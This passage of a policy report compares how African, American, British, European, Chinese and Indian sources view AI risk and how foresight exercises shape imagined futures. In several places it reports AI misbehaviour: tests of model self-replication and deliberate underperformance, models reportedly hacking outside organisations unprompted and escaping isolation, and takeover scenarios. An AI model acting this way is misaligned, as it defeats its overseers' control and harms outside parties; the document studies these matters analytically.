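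A government's strategy and its speeches can give different impressions. Ethiopia's strategy pays a fair amount of attention to safety, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". A strategy may also be a poor guide to what a government does. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful activity on AI safety in only five countries: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Nigeria is not among them, although its strategy has one of the two highest safety ratings. The ratings are also two readers' judgements, and those for speeches are based on only about three documents per government.

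Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay attention to immediate harms, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, but almost none to "structural" risks. These include AI systems with goals of their own, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and dependence on foreign technology. They are probably right about AI systems with their own goals, but their conclusion about dependence seems too strong. The AU lists the AI divide and foreign influence among its main risks, the Kigali signatories want "sovereign" computing centres, and Kenya's strategy covers the power of platforms. African officials may have few detailed plans for reducing dependence, but they often talk about it.

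### Missing services, extraction and languages

Optimists often compare AI to the mobile phone, which spread across Africa without needing a landline network first. They hope AI can make up for a shortage of doctors and teachers in the same way. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage, according to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a $50 million plan, which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced in January 2026, to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. That is about $50,000 per clinic, which would not pay a doctor for long in most places but might help the existing nurses see more patients.

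The comparison with phones has limits, because a mobile phone can do the job of a landline, but an AI assistant that recommends a blood test can't draw the blood. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, has argued that Africa should not be talking about AI while so many of its people lack power. Chinasa Okolo, writing for Brookings, warns against technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve problems whose causes are social or political.

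Other researchers think AI could leave Africa worse off even if it works well. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology companies now seek the kind of control that colonial powers once took by force. She says companies present collecting Africans' data as a way to help them, while imported systems crowd out local products and leave countries dependent on foreign software. Others extend the argument to labour and minerals. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer. Congo supplies cobalt for batteries, but most of the profit from the finished devices goes to other countries.

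Birhane's argument is mainly about who has power and who profits, so fewer AI errors would not answer it. It is weaker as a forecast because it doesn't include an estimate of how much a country would lose by refusing foreign AI. A health minister who turned down OpenAI's tools would keep patients' data from a foreign company, but might leave nurses without help they want.

Some African researchers have responded by building the technology themselves. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting that began in South Africa in 2017, trains Africans to shape and own AI as well as use it. Masakhane, a volunteer network whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, works on African languages. Its members include translators and native speakers with no training in computer science. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports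 that the network had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages.

Africa has about 2,000 languages, so 30 is a small fraction. The share of people covered is much larger, because languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Amharic have tens of millions of speakers each. Community work does not fully avoid the problem Birhane describes, since a foreign company can train its models on any dataset that volunteers publish openly. But the volunteers choose the dataset's contents and keep the skills they learned while making it.

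### Being left out

The most common African worry about AI is that the continent will miss its benefits. A minister who fears being left behind must expect AI to be very valuable to the countries that have it, because missing out on a disappointing technology would do little harm.

People can be left out of AI as users or as owners, and many Africans are still left out as users. According to the AU, 40 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2023, up from 20 per cent in 2015. The figure is below 13 per cent in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* Only 51.5 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

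Africans have even less as owners of AI. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. The AU noted that all of the world's supercomputers were in just 30 countries in 2023, and calls the lack of powerful computers one of the main barriers to AI in Africa. Morocco is trying to develop AI at home rather than import it, and plans a $256 million fund for start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*). The fund is large for one African country, but only about a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

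Wider use of AI can make the ownership problem worse. If the OpenAI and Gates Foundation plan succeeds, patients in a thousand clinics will benefit from AI and their health systems will depend more on an American company. Advocates of African interests in AI could disagree about the plan, since those who mainly fear exclusion will probably welcome it and those who mainly fear extraction may not.

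### Why catastrophic risk might concern Africa

The ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, argues that Africans should also care about disasters caused by frontier AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, wrote with Iradukunda and Cass-Beggs, considers the question for developing countries in general. Ireri and colleagues make the fuller argument about Africa, beginning with the definition of a catastrophe.

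Anthropic and OpenAI define the worst harms as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues compare how a loss of $200 billion would affect Britain and Kenya. Britain would lose about 6 per cent of a year's output and could borrow to recover. For Kenya, the loss would be about 150 per cent of a year's output and twenty times its foreign reserves, and the country would probably need decades of international help. A disaster could therefore ruin Kenya and still be far too small to meet the companies' definition.

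Ireri and colleagues propose replacing the companies' financial threshold with 5 per cent of a country's GDP, while keeping the threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Little would change for Britain, where 5 per cent is about $180 billion, close to the companies' figure. The threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. Developers may object that they can't test for every way a model might cause losses of $41 million. The proposal limits this problem by counting only harm that is sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition could be hard to prove in a country where power cuts and hospital failures are already common.

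They also argue that safety tests designed in rich countries can miss dangers elsewhere. They treat risk as a combination of a hazard, a weakness that lets it do damage, and the people or systems exposed to it. Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy around the world. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but public health systems were weaker. Similarly, an AI model that gave bad advice during an epidemic might do limited damage in London, where doctors could check it, but much more in a district with one nurse and no reliable electricity. About 1 per cent of the world's health data comes from African countries, so the model's developers might not notice the problem in advance.

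Ireri and colleagues argue that a misaligned model that has learned to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London", because the mathematics of training is the same everywhere. But they think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but not in a language that its developers rarely tested. If so, testing models in Africa would also make them safer for everyone else.

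The cost of such tests is an obstacle. They write that a project using 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million tokens. But 50 million tokens cost $500 at that price, so $6,000 looks more like the bill for a year. Hardware is a bigger barrier, since they estimate that a computer cluster able to run the largest open models costs from $40,000 to $300,000 or more.

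They make a good case that an AI disaster of a given size would be worse for Kenya than for Britain. They do not estimate how likely one is, so the argument should persuade only readers who already think that frontier AI could cause serious accidents. It is also compatible with other African views of safety. When the UN secretary-general called in July 2026 for countries to align how they test AI and measure its risks, Orembo objected that he was assuming countries already agreed on what safety is.

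Few people write about AI safety in Africa, and many of them work together. Abungu, Jonathan Shock and Stephanie Kasaon helped write both the ILINA paper and the one by Segun and colleagues. Okolo also worked on the ILINA paper, and she and Shock commented on Iluobe and Selvan's study. British and Canadian public money supported some of this research. The conclusions may still be right, but three papers by overlapping groups are not independent evidence of African opinion. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* suggests that the Africa AI Council, which the Kigali signatories endorsed, could help the field grow.

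### Whom the surveys reached

International surveys have included too few Africans to show what African policymakers and researchers expect from AI, and studies carried out in Africa have mostly asked other groups about other topics.

*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent survey, of 156 people, mainly students and university staff, in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. However, 58 per cent of the responses came from Ghana and only about eight from Kenya. The largest age group was 18 to 24. Respondents generally agreed that AI would shape their field within five to ten years, but students averaged only 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how often they did coursework or research involving AI. Because the respondents have little experience of working on AI, their answers can't represent the views of African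 AI researchers.

*Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 Nigerian lawyers and a focus group with seven more. The lawyers had limited confidence in Nigeria's institutions and wanted rules adapted to local conditions rather than copied from abroad. The study is useful evidence of how Nigerian lawyers see regulation, but it contains little about what they think AI will be able to do. The AU also cites a 2021 UNESCO survey of policy needs in 32 African countries, which predates ChatGPT.

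None of these studies estimates when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. African researchers may expect both sooner than their governments do, or they may think the subject is overblown. The Deep Learning Indaba brings hundreds of them together every year, so it would be an easy place to survey them.

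## How the United States, Britain and the European Union differ from one another

Researchers have surveyed Western AI experts far more often than African ones, and have found that Western experts expect different things. American officials predict a new industrial revolution and worry most that China will lead it. The European Union wrote its AI law mainly to protect people from unfair or unsafe uses of AI, while British officials test whether models are acquiring the skills to escape human control. Western researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is near, and some doubt that the idea makes sense.

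### What the three governments expect

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump's advisers predicted "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". They gave no date for human-level AI. They expected AI to complement American workers rather than replace them, but also asked the Labor Department to plan for a range of effects on jobs, so they may have been less sure than they sounded. They thought slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of capable models. Chinese officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion a month later, when they issued the AI Plus policy.

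Trump's advisers worried most about losing the AI race. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They worried next about theft and misuse, and told a testing centre in the Commerce Department to check whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

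The Americans came closest to discussing loss of control when they admitted that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University had made a similar observation and concluded that people had already lost control. The Americans concluded that unpredictable models would be hard to use in defence, and proposed a military research programme on understanding and controlling them. That research could still help prevent a loss of control, even though it was proposed for defence.

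The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of an annual economic report, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. African ministers fear that AI will widen the gap between countries in the same way. Both sides expect AI to be similarly important, but they differ on who will be ahead.

American documents have recently become harder to interpret. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI would be called "super intelligence" from then on. A week later he signed an order to replace the old term. A federal document that mentions super intelligence may now be about an ordinary chatbot, so the phrase is not evidence that officials expect machines to surpass people.

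The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. These rules don't depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become, since even a simple program can wrongly refuse someone a loan.

The Act also covers more speculative dangers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. The preamble's examples include help with making weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models.

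The first substantive amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's press statement *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products will apply from August 2028. The amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delays for a general pause in regulation. The Council gave competitiveness and legal certainty as its reasons, so the delays don't show that European governments have become less worried about biased hiring software.

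Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body rather than a regulator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it "plausible" that progress in the coming years will lead to capabilities that people widely recognise as AGI. The report says it is not a forecast, but this statement is closer to a prediction of human-level AI than anything in the American plan.

The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Like the Americans, it tests for skills that would help people attack computers or make weapons, but it also tests for skills that a model would need to evade human control. One is self-replication, or copying itself onto other computers. Models' success rate on simplified versions of this task rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Some models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to. The institute had no evidence of models attempting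 either spontaneously, but its results cover only models released by October 2025. In the summer of 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations without being asked to.

### Researchers who expect superintelligence soon

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones.

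Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10 per cent that a typical researcher gave on one question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But Hubinger's forecast is much more alarming, because it was about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human power.

The people giving these warnings also differ about how soon the danger will come. Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" (The New Indian Express, *'AI could kill us by decade-end'*, 2026), but he worried about a future superintelligence, which he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's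 human extinction warning*, 2026).

Their argument begins with AI that improves itself. Researchers have no reliable way to make such AI do what people want. Marks says they have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Companies keep building AI anyway, partly because each fears that a less responsible rival would overtake it. That fear could explain why people who expect a catastrophe still work at these companies, although it is also a convenient belief for them.

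Marks cited the summer's break-ins as evidence that models already do things nobody has asked for. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the American computer scientist Cal Newport draws a milder conclusion from one of them, an attack on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He has a point about the scale of the damage, because breaking into a company is much easier than defeating everyone who tries to stop you. But Marks was concerned with obedience, and a model that ignores its limits while it is fairly weak gives some reason to worry about what a stronger one would do.

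Others doubt that AI companies' employees are good judges. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in it makes people less reliable commentators. He was writing as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and talk of extremely powerful products might attract investors. That motive fits chief executives better than Coxon, who gave up his job. But people who expect superintelligence are probably more likely to join a company trying to build it, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

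A bad motive doesn't make a warning false, either. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published in India by Newslaundry, accepts that company leaders may be serving themselves but argues that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. A "normal" technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

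Much of their case is about how slowly inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. In programming, researchers first develop language models, then companies turn them into products such as AI code editors. Some people then start making simple apps with these, and finally everyone adapts, perhaps by having software made to fit their own needs. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. A hospital that buys an AI product still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

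For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, but much of a lawyer's work is different.

They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that humans became powerful by using tools rather than through raw intelligence, and that AI is another tool that can make people more powerful. To control AI, they recommend methods such as monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. They oppose trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would instead make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks.

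The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it.

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly, because these companies can use new models in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress inside laboratories is also limited, because AI has to learn from the real world, which takes time. That is plausible for medicine, where a trial can last years, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds.

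The break-ins of 2026 are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to isolate the models they were testing, which is the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It failed even though the two companies have more expertise than almost anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is probably that the companies isolated the models badly and that better isolation would have worked. Nobody died, and the companies found out what had happened, but whether that is reassuring depends on how capable the next models are.

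Better models don't by themselves refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the far stronger models of 2026 shouldn't lead readers to reject it. A better test is whether AI transforms whole industries within a few years or over decades, but anyone who fears an intelligence explosion will think it too dangerous to wait for the result.

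### Present harms and Pew's survey

Ball belongs to a third group, who think predictions of apocalypse distract people from AI's existing problems. Their case is strongest for harms people already suffer, such as those from deepfakes and biased software, because politicians have limited time and extinction is still a forecast.

But there is little sign that fear of extinction has pushed present harms aside in Western policy. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses to help its economy. The Action Plan told a federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks, to protect free speech. Neither decision was about superintelligence. At least in government, concern about growth and disputes over speech seem to be bigger obstacles to protection from present harms than fear of extinction is. The EU also shows that one law can cover both hiring software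 and models that might escape control.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, offers better evidence of what ordinary experts worry about. In the summer and autumn of 2024 it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, found through the author and speaker lists of AI conferences. It also surveyed more than 5,000 American adults. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports how many in each group were extremely or very concerned about various harms.

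| Concern | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public. Forty-seven per cent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of adults. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of adults. The experts' jobs may partly explain the gap, because people who build AI can expect to profit from it even if it makes others poorer.

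More experts feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. However, 53 per cent had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively, and 55 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust of companies was much more common among experts at universities (60 per cent) than among those at private companies (39 per cent). Fifty-three per cent of the male experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30 per cent of the women.

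Pew's survey shows that worry about everyday harms is common among American experts, not just among campaigners. The University College London survey found the same among researchers from many countries. Pew's survey can't settle the argument about superintelligence, because its list of concerns did not include extinction or loss of control. Its answers are also two years old and come only from the United States.

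### Doubts about release and the bills in Congress

By late November 2026, some of the worry inside AI companies had moved from future systems to existing models. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

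This is not a survey, so it can't show how common such doubts are. It is also consistent with Hubinger's view that current models pose a low risk of extinction. A model with no chance of killing everyone could still be too dangerous to release because criminals would use it to break into banks.

Some members of Congress now want much stronger rules than Trump's advisers proposed in 2025. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they demand:

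- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Schiff's bill would go further than the EU's AI Act in one respect, since European law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The SAFE AI Act is closest to what the worried researchers want, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until mid-2028, which is probably too late for anyone who shares Christiano's fears about the very near term.

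The bills show what their sponsors think, not what Congress as a whole expects. So far only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act.

### Whether the West disagrees more with itself than with other regions

Individual Western experts differ more from one another than the average Western expert differs from the average Asian one. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, while Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the regional medians for a similar catastrophe were 5 and 10 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair, because individuals nearly always vary more than the averages of large groups.

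Comparing averages with averages is fairer and gives mixed results. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents educated in North America expected high-level machine intelligence in 74 years, and those educated in Asia expected it in 30. Europeans fell in between, so the West was divided on timing, though less than North America and Asia were. In 2023, the North American and European medians for extinction risk were the same, so the only regional gap was with Asia. Researchers have not asked representative samples in all four communities the same questions, and the gaps may have changed since 2023.

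Official policies don't divide neatly between the West and everyone else either. The American plan, under which officials are to remove obstacles to AI, has more in common with India's principle of "Innovation over Restraint" than with the EU's AI Act. Chinese regulators' scenario of an AI that copies itself and seeks power is closer to what British officials test for than to anything in the American plan.

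The regions probably differ more about who will benefit. European officials worry about falling behind the United States and China, but the EU's market is so valuable that American companies usually change their products to comply with its laws. African governments expect to depend on the same companies and have much less power over them.

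## How foresight exercises arrive at different futures

Before anyone writes a scenario, the organisers of a foresight exercise choose who takes part, how far ahead to look and what to vary. These choices settle much of the outcome because each one rules out some futures. American, British and European organisers have mostly asked how fast AI will improve and who will control it. One African project asked whose values and knowledge AI would serve, and a group of Chinese scientists asked what technology could achieve by 2049.

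### Who pays and who takes part

Governments often commission scenarios to test their own policies. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. British officials developed them with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, held workshops with outside experts, and reused a method from 2023, when more than 70 experts had taken part. They left new action by the British government out of all five so that colleagues could test policies against each future. Ministers' inaction in the scenarios, even if AI gets out of hand, is therefore an assumption of the exercise rather than a finding.

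An exercise's purpose also affects how grim its futures are. Officials quickly put together the 2023 scenarios, published in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, for that November's AI safety summit, and deliberately left out largely benign futures. For the 2026 set, they added a hopeful one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. Anyone comparing the two sets could mistake this change for growing optimism.

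The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, wanted instead to predict the future accurately, so its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells one detailed story with two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee gets AI under control just in time and negotiates a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

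The team informed the plot with about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players act out the development of AGI. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The page mentions no Chinese officials or engineers, so the players who decided what Beijing would do were probably guessing as outsiders.

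*The future of AI in Africa* (Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) describes four futures for 2050. Four young researchers from different parts of Africa reviewed earlier work, looked for early signs of change and helped write the scenarios. The project held online workshops in the second half of 2022 and a workshop in Dakar. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues call the work normative, meaning it is partly about the future they want.

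The School of International Futures (SOIF), a London organisation, led the project with support from Canadian and Swedish public agencies. The participants' views are still African, but the programme's aim was inclusive and responsible AI, so it was unlikely to produce a future in which Africans do without AI altogether.

A company can similarly narrow the choice of futures. Microsoft's *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024) came out of a November 2023 workshop in Nairobi, which Microsoft led with partners including the University of Pretoria and the African Union's development agency. The paper presents "A Dystopia with Generative AI" and "A Utopia with Generative AI", and in both scenarios Africans use generative AI, which Microsoft sells.

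Some African foresight programmes give AI much less attention. For the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa 2043*, analysts in South Africa compared the continent's current path with eight scenarios for particular sectors. The Dutch and Swedish governments helped fund the project, and the institute uses a forecasting model from the University of Denver. *Predicting a brighter future for Africa* (Cilliers and Signé, 2025) argues that labour is still Africa's main source of growth despite AI. Jakkie Cilliers heads the institute's futures programme, and this view gives it little reason to build scenarios around AI.

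### How far ahead, and from what starting point

In scenarios that look only a few years ahead, technology has to drive most of the events, because power grids and school systems change little in four years. If society looks very different by 2030, AI is the most likely cause. Over 25 years, institutions can change too. In "Another Green World", one of the African scenarios, digital hubs and cooperatives turn rural communities from victims of crises into leaders of innovation, which hardly anyone would expect by 2030.

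Where an exercise starts matters as much as where it ends. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few reach a third world war. Players cannot explore futures in which the theft failed or AI stopped improving in 2026, because the organisers have already ruled them out.

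The team first put AGI in 2027 because that was the median estimate of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and its views shifted as it worked. In November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely single year when the scenario came out, but that the team's medians were somewhat later. These are compatible because someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon, but might take decades, can consider 2027 the most likely year and still put the chance of AGI arriving by then below 50 per cent.

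Differences caused by the date of an exercise can also look regional. The African project held its online workshops around the time ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, most of them probably before it. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues still described AI as "narrow", meaning each system handles one kind of task. Superintelligence may therefore be absent from their four summaries as much because of the date as because of the region.

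### Choosing what to vary

The British officials began in 2023 with five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible futures. They checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

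For the 2026 update, the officials added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. This allows 15,625 combinations, of which the five scenarios are a tiny sample. The experts had voted for variety rather than likelihood, so the number of scenarios that include an outcome doesn't indicate how probable it is. For example, AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems in only one scenario, Take-Off, but the officials declined to estimate the likelihood of that or any other scenario.

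*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a similar method. The team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, mainly by removing those that seemed to be causes or consequences of the others. For example, it removed job losses because it considered them a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The team turned the remaining nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. It discarded any that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into five scenarios with two endings each.

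One of those cuts shows how much the organisers can shape the results. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the Centre wanted fewer scenarios. Ruling out that pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 possible combinations of answers to the nine questions. A reader who skipped the section on method could conclude that releasing such models always leads to large-scale misuse. That would be a serious mistake for an African or Indian official who hopes to build on open models rather than rent foreign ones.

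The African project's researchers looked for trends in a different set of categories, namely ecosystems, resources, economic well-being and social well-being. They found eleven trends, including population growth, data sovereignty and the preservation of African identity. None of the eleven was about how fast AI would improve. As writers in Africa Is a Country argue, the way people talk about AI in Africa affects which futures they can imagine.

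China's engineering academy and national science foundation run a much larger official exercise, a Delphi survey about engineering in general. *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* ("Methods and application of technology foresight for China's engineering to 2040"; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it. In the second round, 2,925 experts answered questions about the importance, timing and obstacles of 922 technologies, from batteries to brain-like computing. This round added "harm or ethical risk" as one of ten possible obstacles. Experts could therefore record that a technology's dangers might hold it back, but none of the standard questions asked what would happen if those dangers did not stop its development.

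### Six exercises compared

AI is central to all six exercises in the table, although the Chinese one treats it as the first of ten technologies. Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University, presented the Chinese exercise, *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*, at a scientists' forum in Tengchong. *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* summarises the exercise in English and notes that it is not an official position. The Indian entry is the jobs roadmap by the government think tank NITI Aayog. "Who acts" means whose choices matter most in the scenarios.

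| Exercise | Horizon | Main uncertainty | Worst outcome | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (United States) | About 2030 | Whether the leading company slows down | AI kills everyone | One American company, Washington and Beijing |
| Government Office for Science (Britain) | 2030 | How capable AI becomes, plus five others | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems | AI companies, the United States and China |
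| Centre for Future Generations (EU) | About 2029 | Speed of progress and concentration of control | People lose control of powerful AI | AI companies and governments |
| Karuri-Sebina and colleagues (Africa) | 2050 | Whose values and knowledge shape AI | Companies exploit a conflict over African identity | Citizens, rural communities and African developers |
| Tengchong forum (China) | 2049 | When each technology matures | Lost dignity and wider social gaps | Scientists and industry |
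| NITI Aayog (India) | 2031 | Whether India acts in time | Up to 2.7 million fewer jobs | Government, companies and universities |

India's exercise is the simplest because NITI Aayog described only two futures, one in which India acts and gains jobs and one in which it doesn't and loses them. The think tank left out the cases where India acts and loses the jobs anyway, or does little and gains them. A finance minister should want to see the first of these before paying for a national retraining scheme. NITI Aayog named its growth report after India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047, but estimated AI's contribution only to 2035.

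The British and European exercises vary both the speed of AI progress and access to AI, while the African project varies ownership, values and access and hardly covers speed. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, varies the speed of progress, whether AI replaces workers or assists them, how far countries coordinate, and whether markets or governments lead research. In Transformation Economy, one of the British scenarios, AI's profits go mostly overseas and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States. African ministers have the same worry about their own countries.

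Exercises that vary the speed of AI progress also differ in what they count as slow. In the slowest British scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and AI agents still struggle with long tasks. The centre finished its scenarios in April 2025, and progress has since continued rather than levelling off. The British officials report that the longest software tasks that leading models could complete in about half of attempts grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

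The Chinese scientists used a single timeline, with early AGI prototypes by 2030, partial self-improvement by 2035 and superintelligence by 2049. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese experts believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. They also argue that AI has to explore the physical world to learn to improve itself and can't do so in a purely digital environment. This is similar to the gradual, robot-based route that ChinaTalk found among Chinese scientists.

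According to the English summary, the Chinese scientists expressed little hesitation, even about superintelligence. They called for technology that serves people, but not for a pause. They had set out to imagine what a good life might look like in 2049, and an exercise with a single path has no natural place for a bad ending, so their lack of hesitation doesn't show that they think disaster is unlikely.

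### How *AI 2027* changed on its way to China

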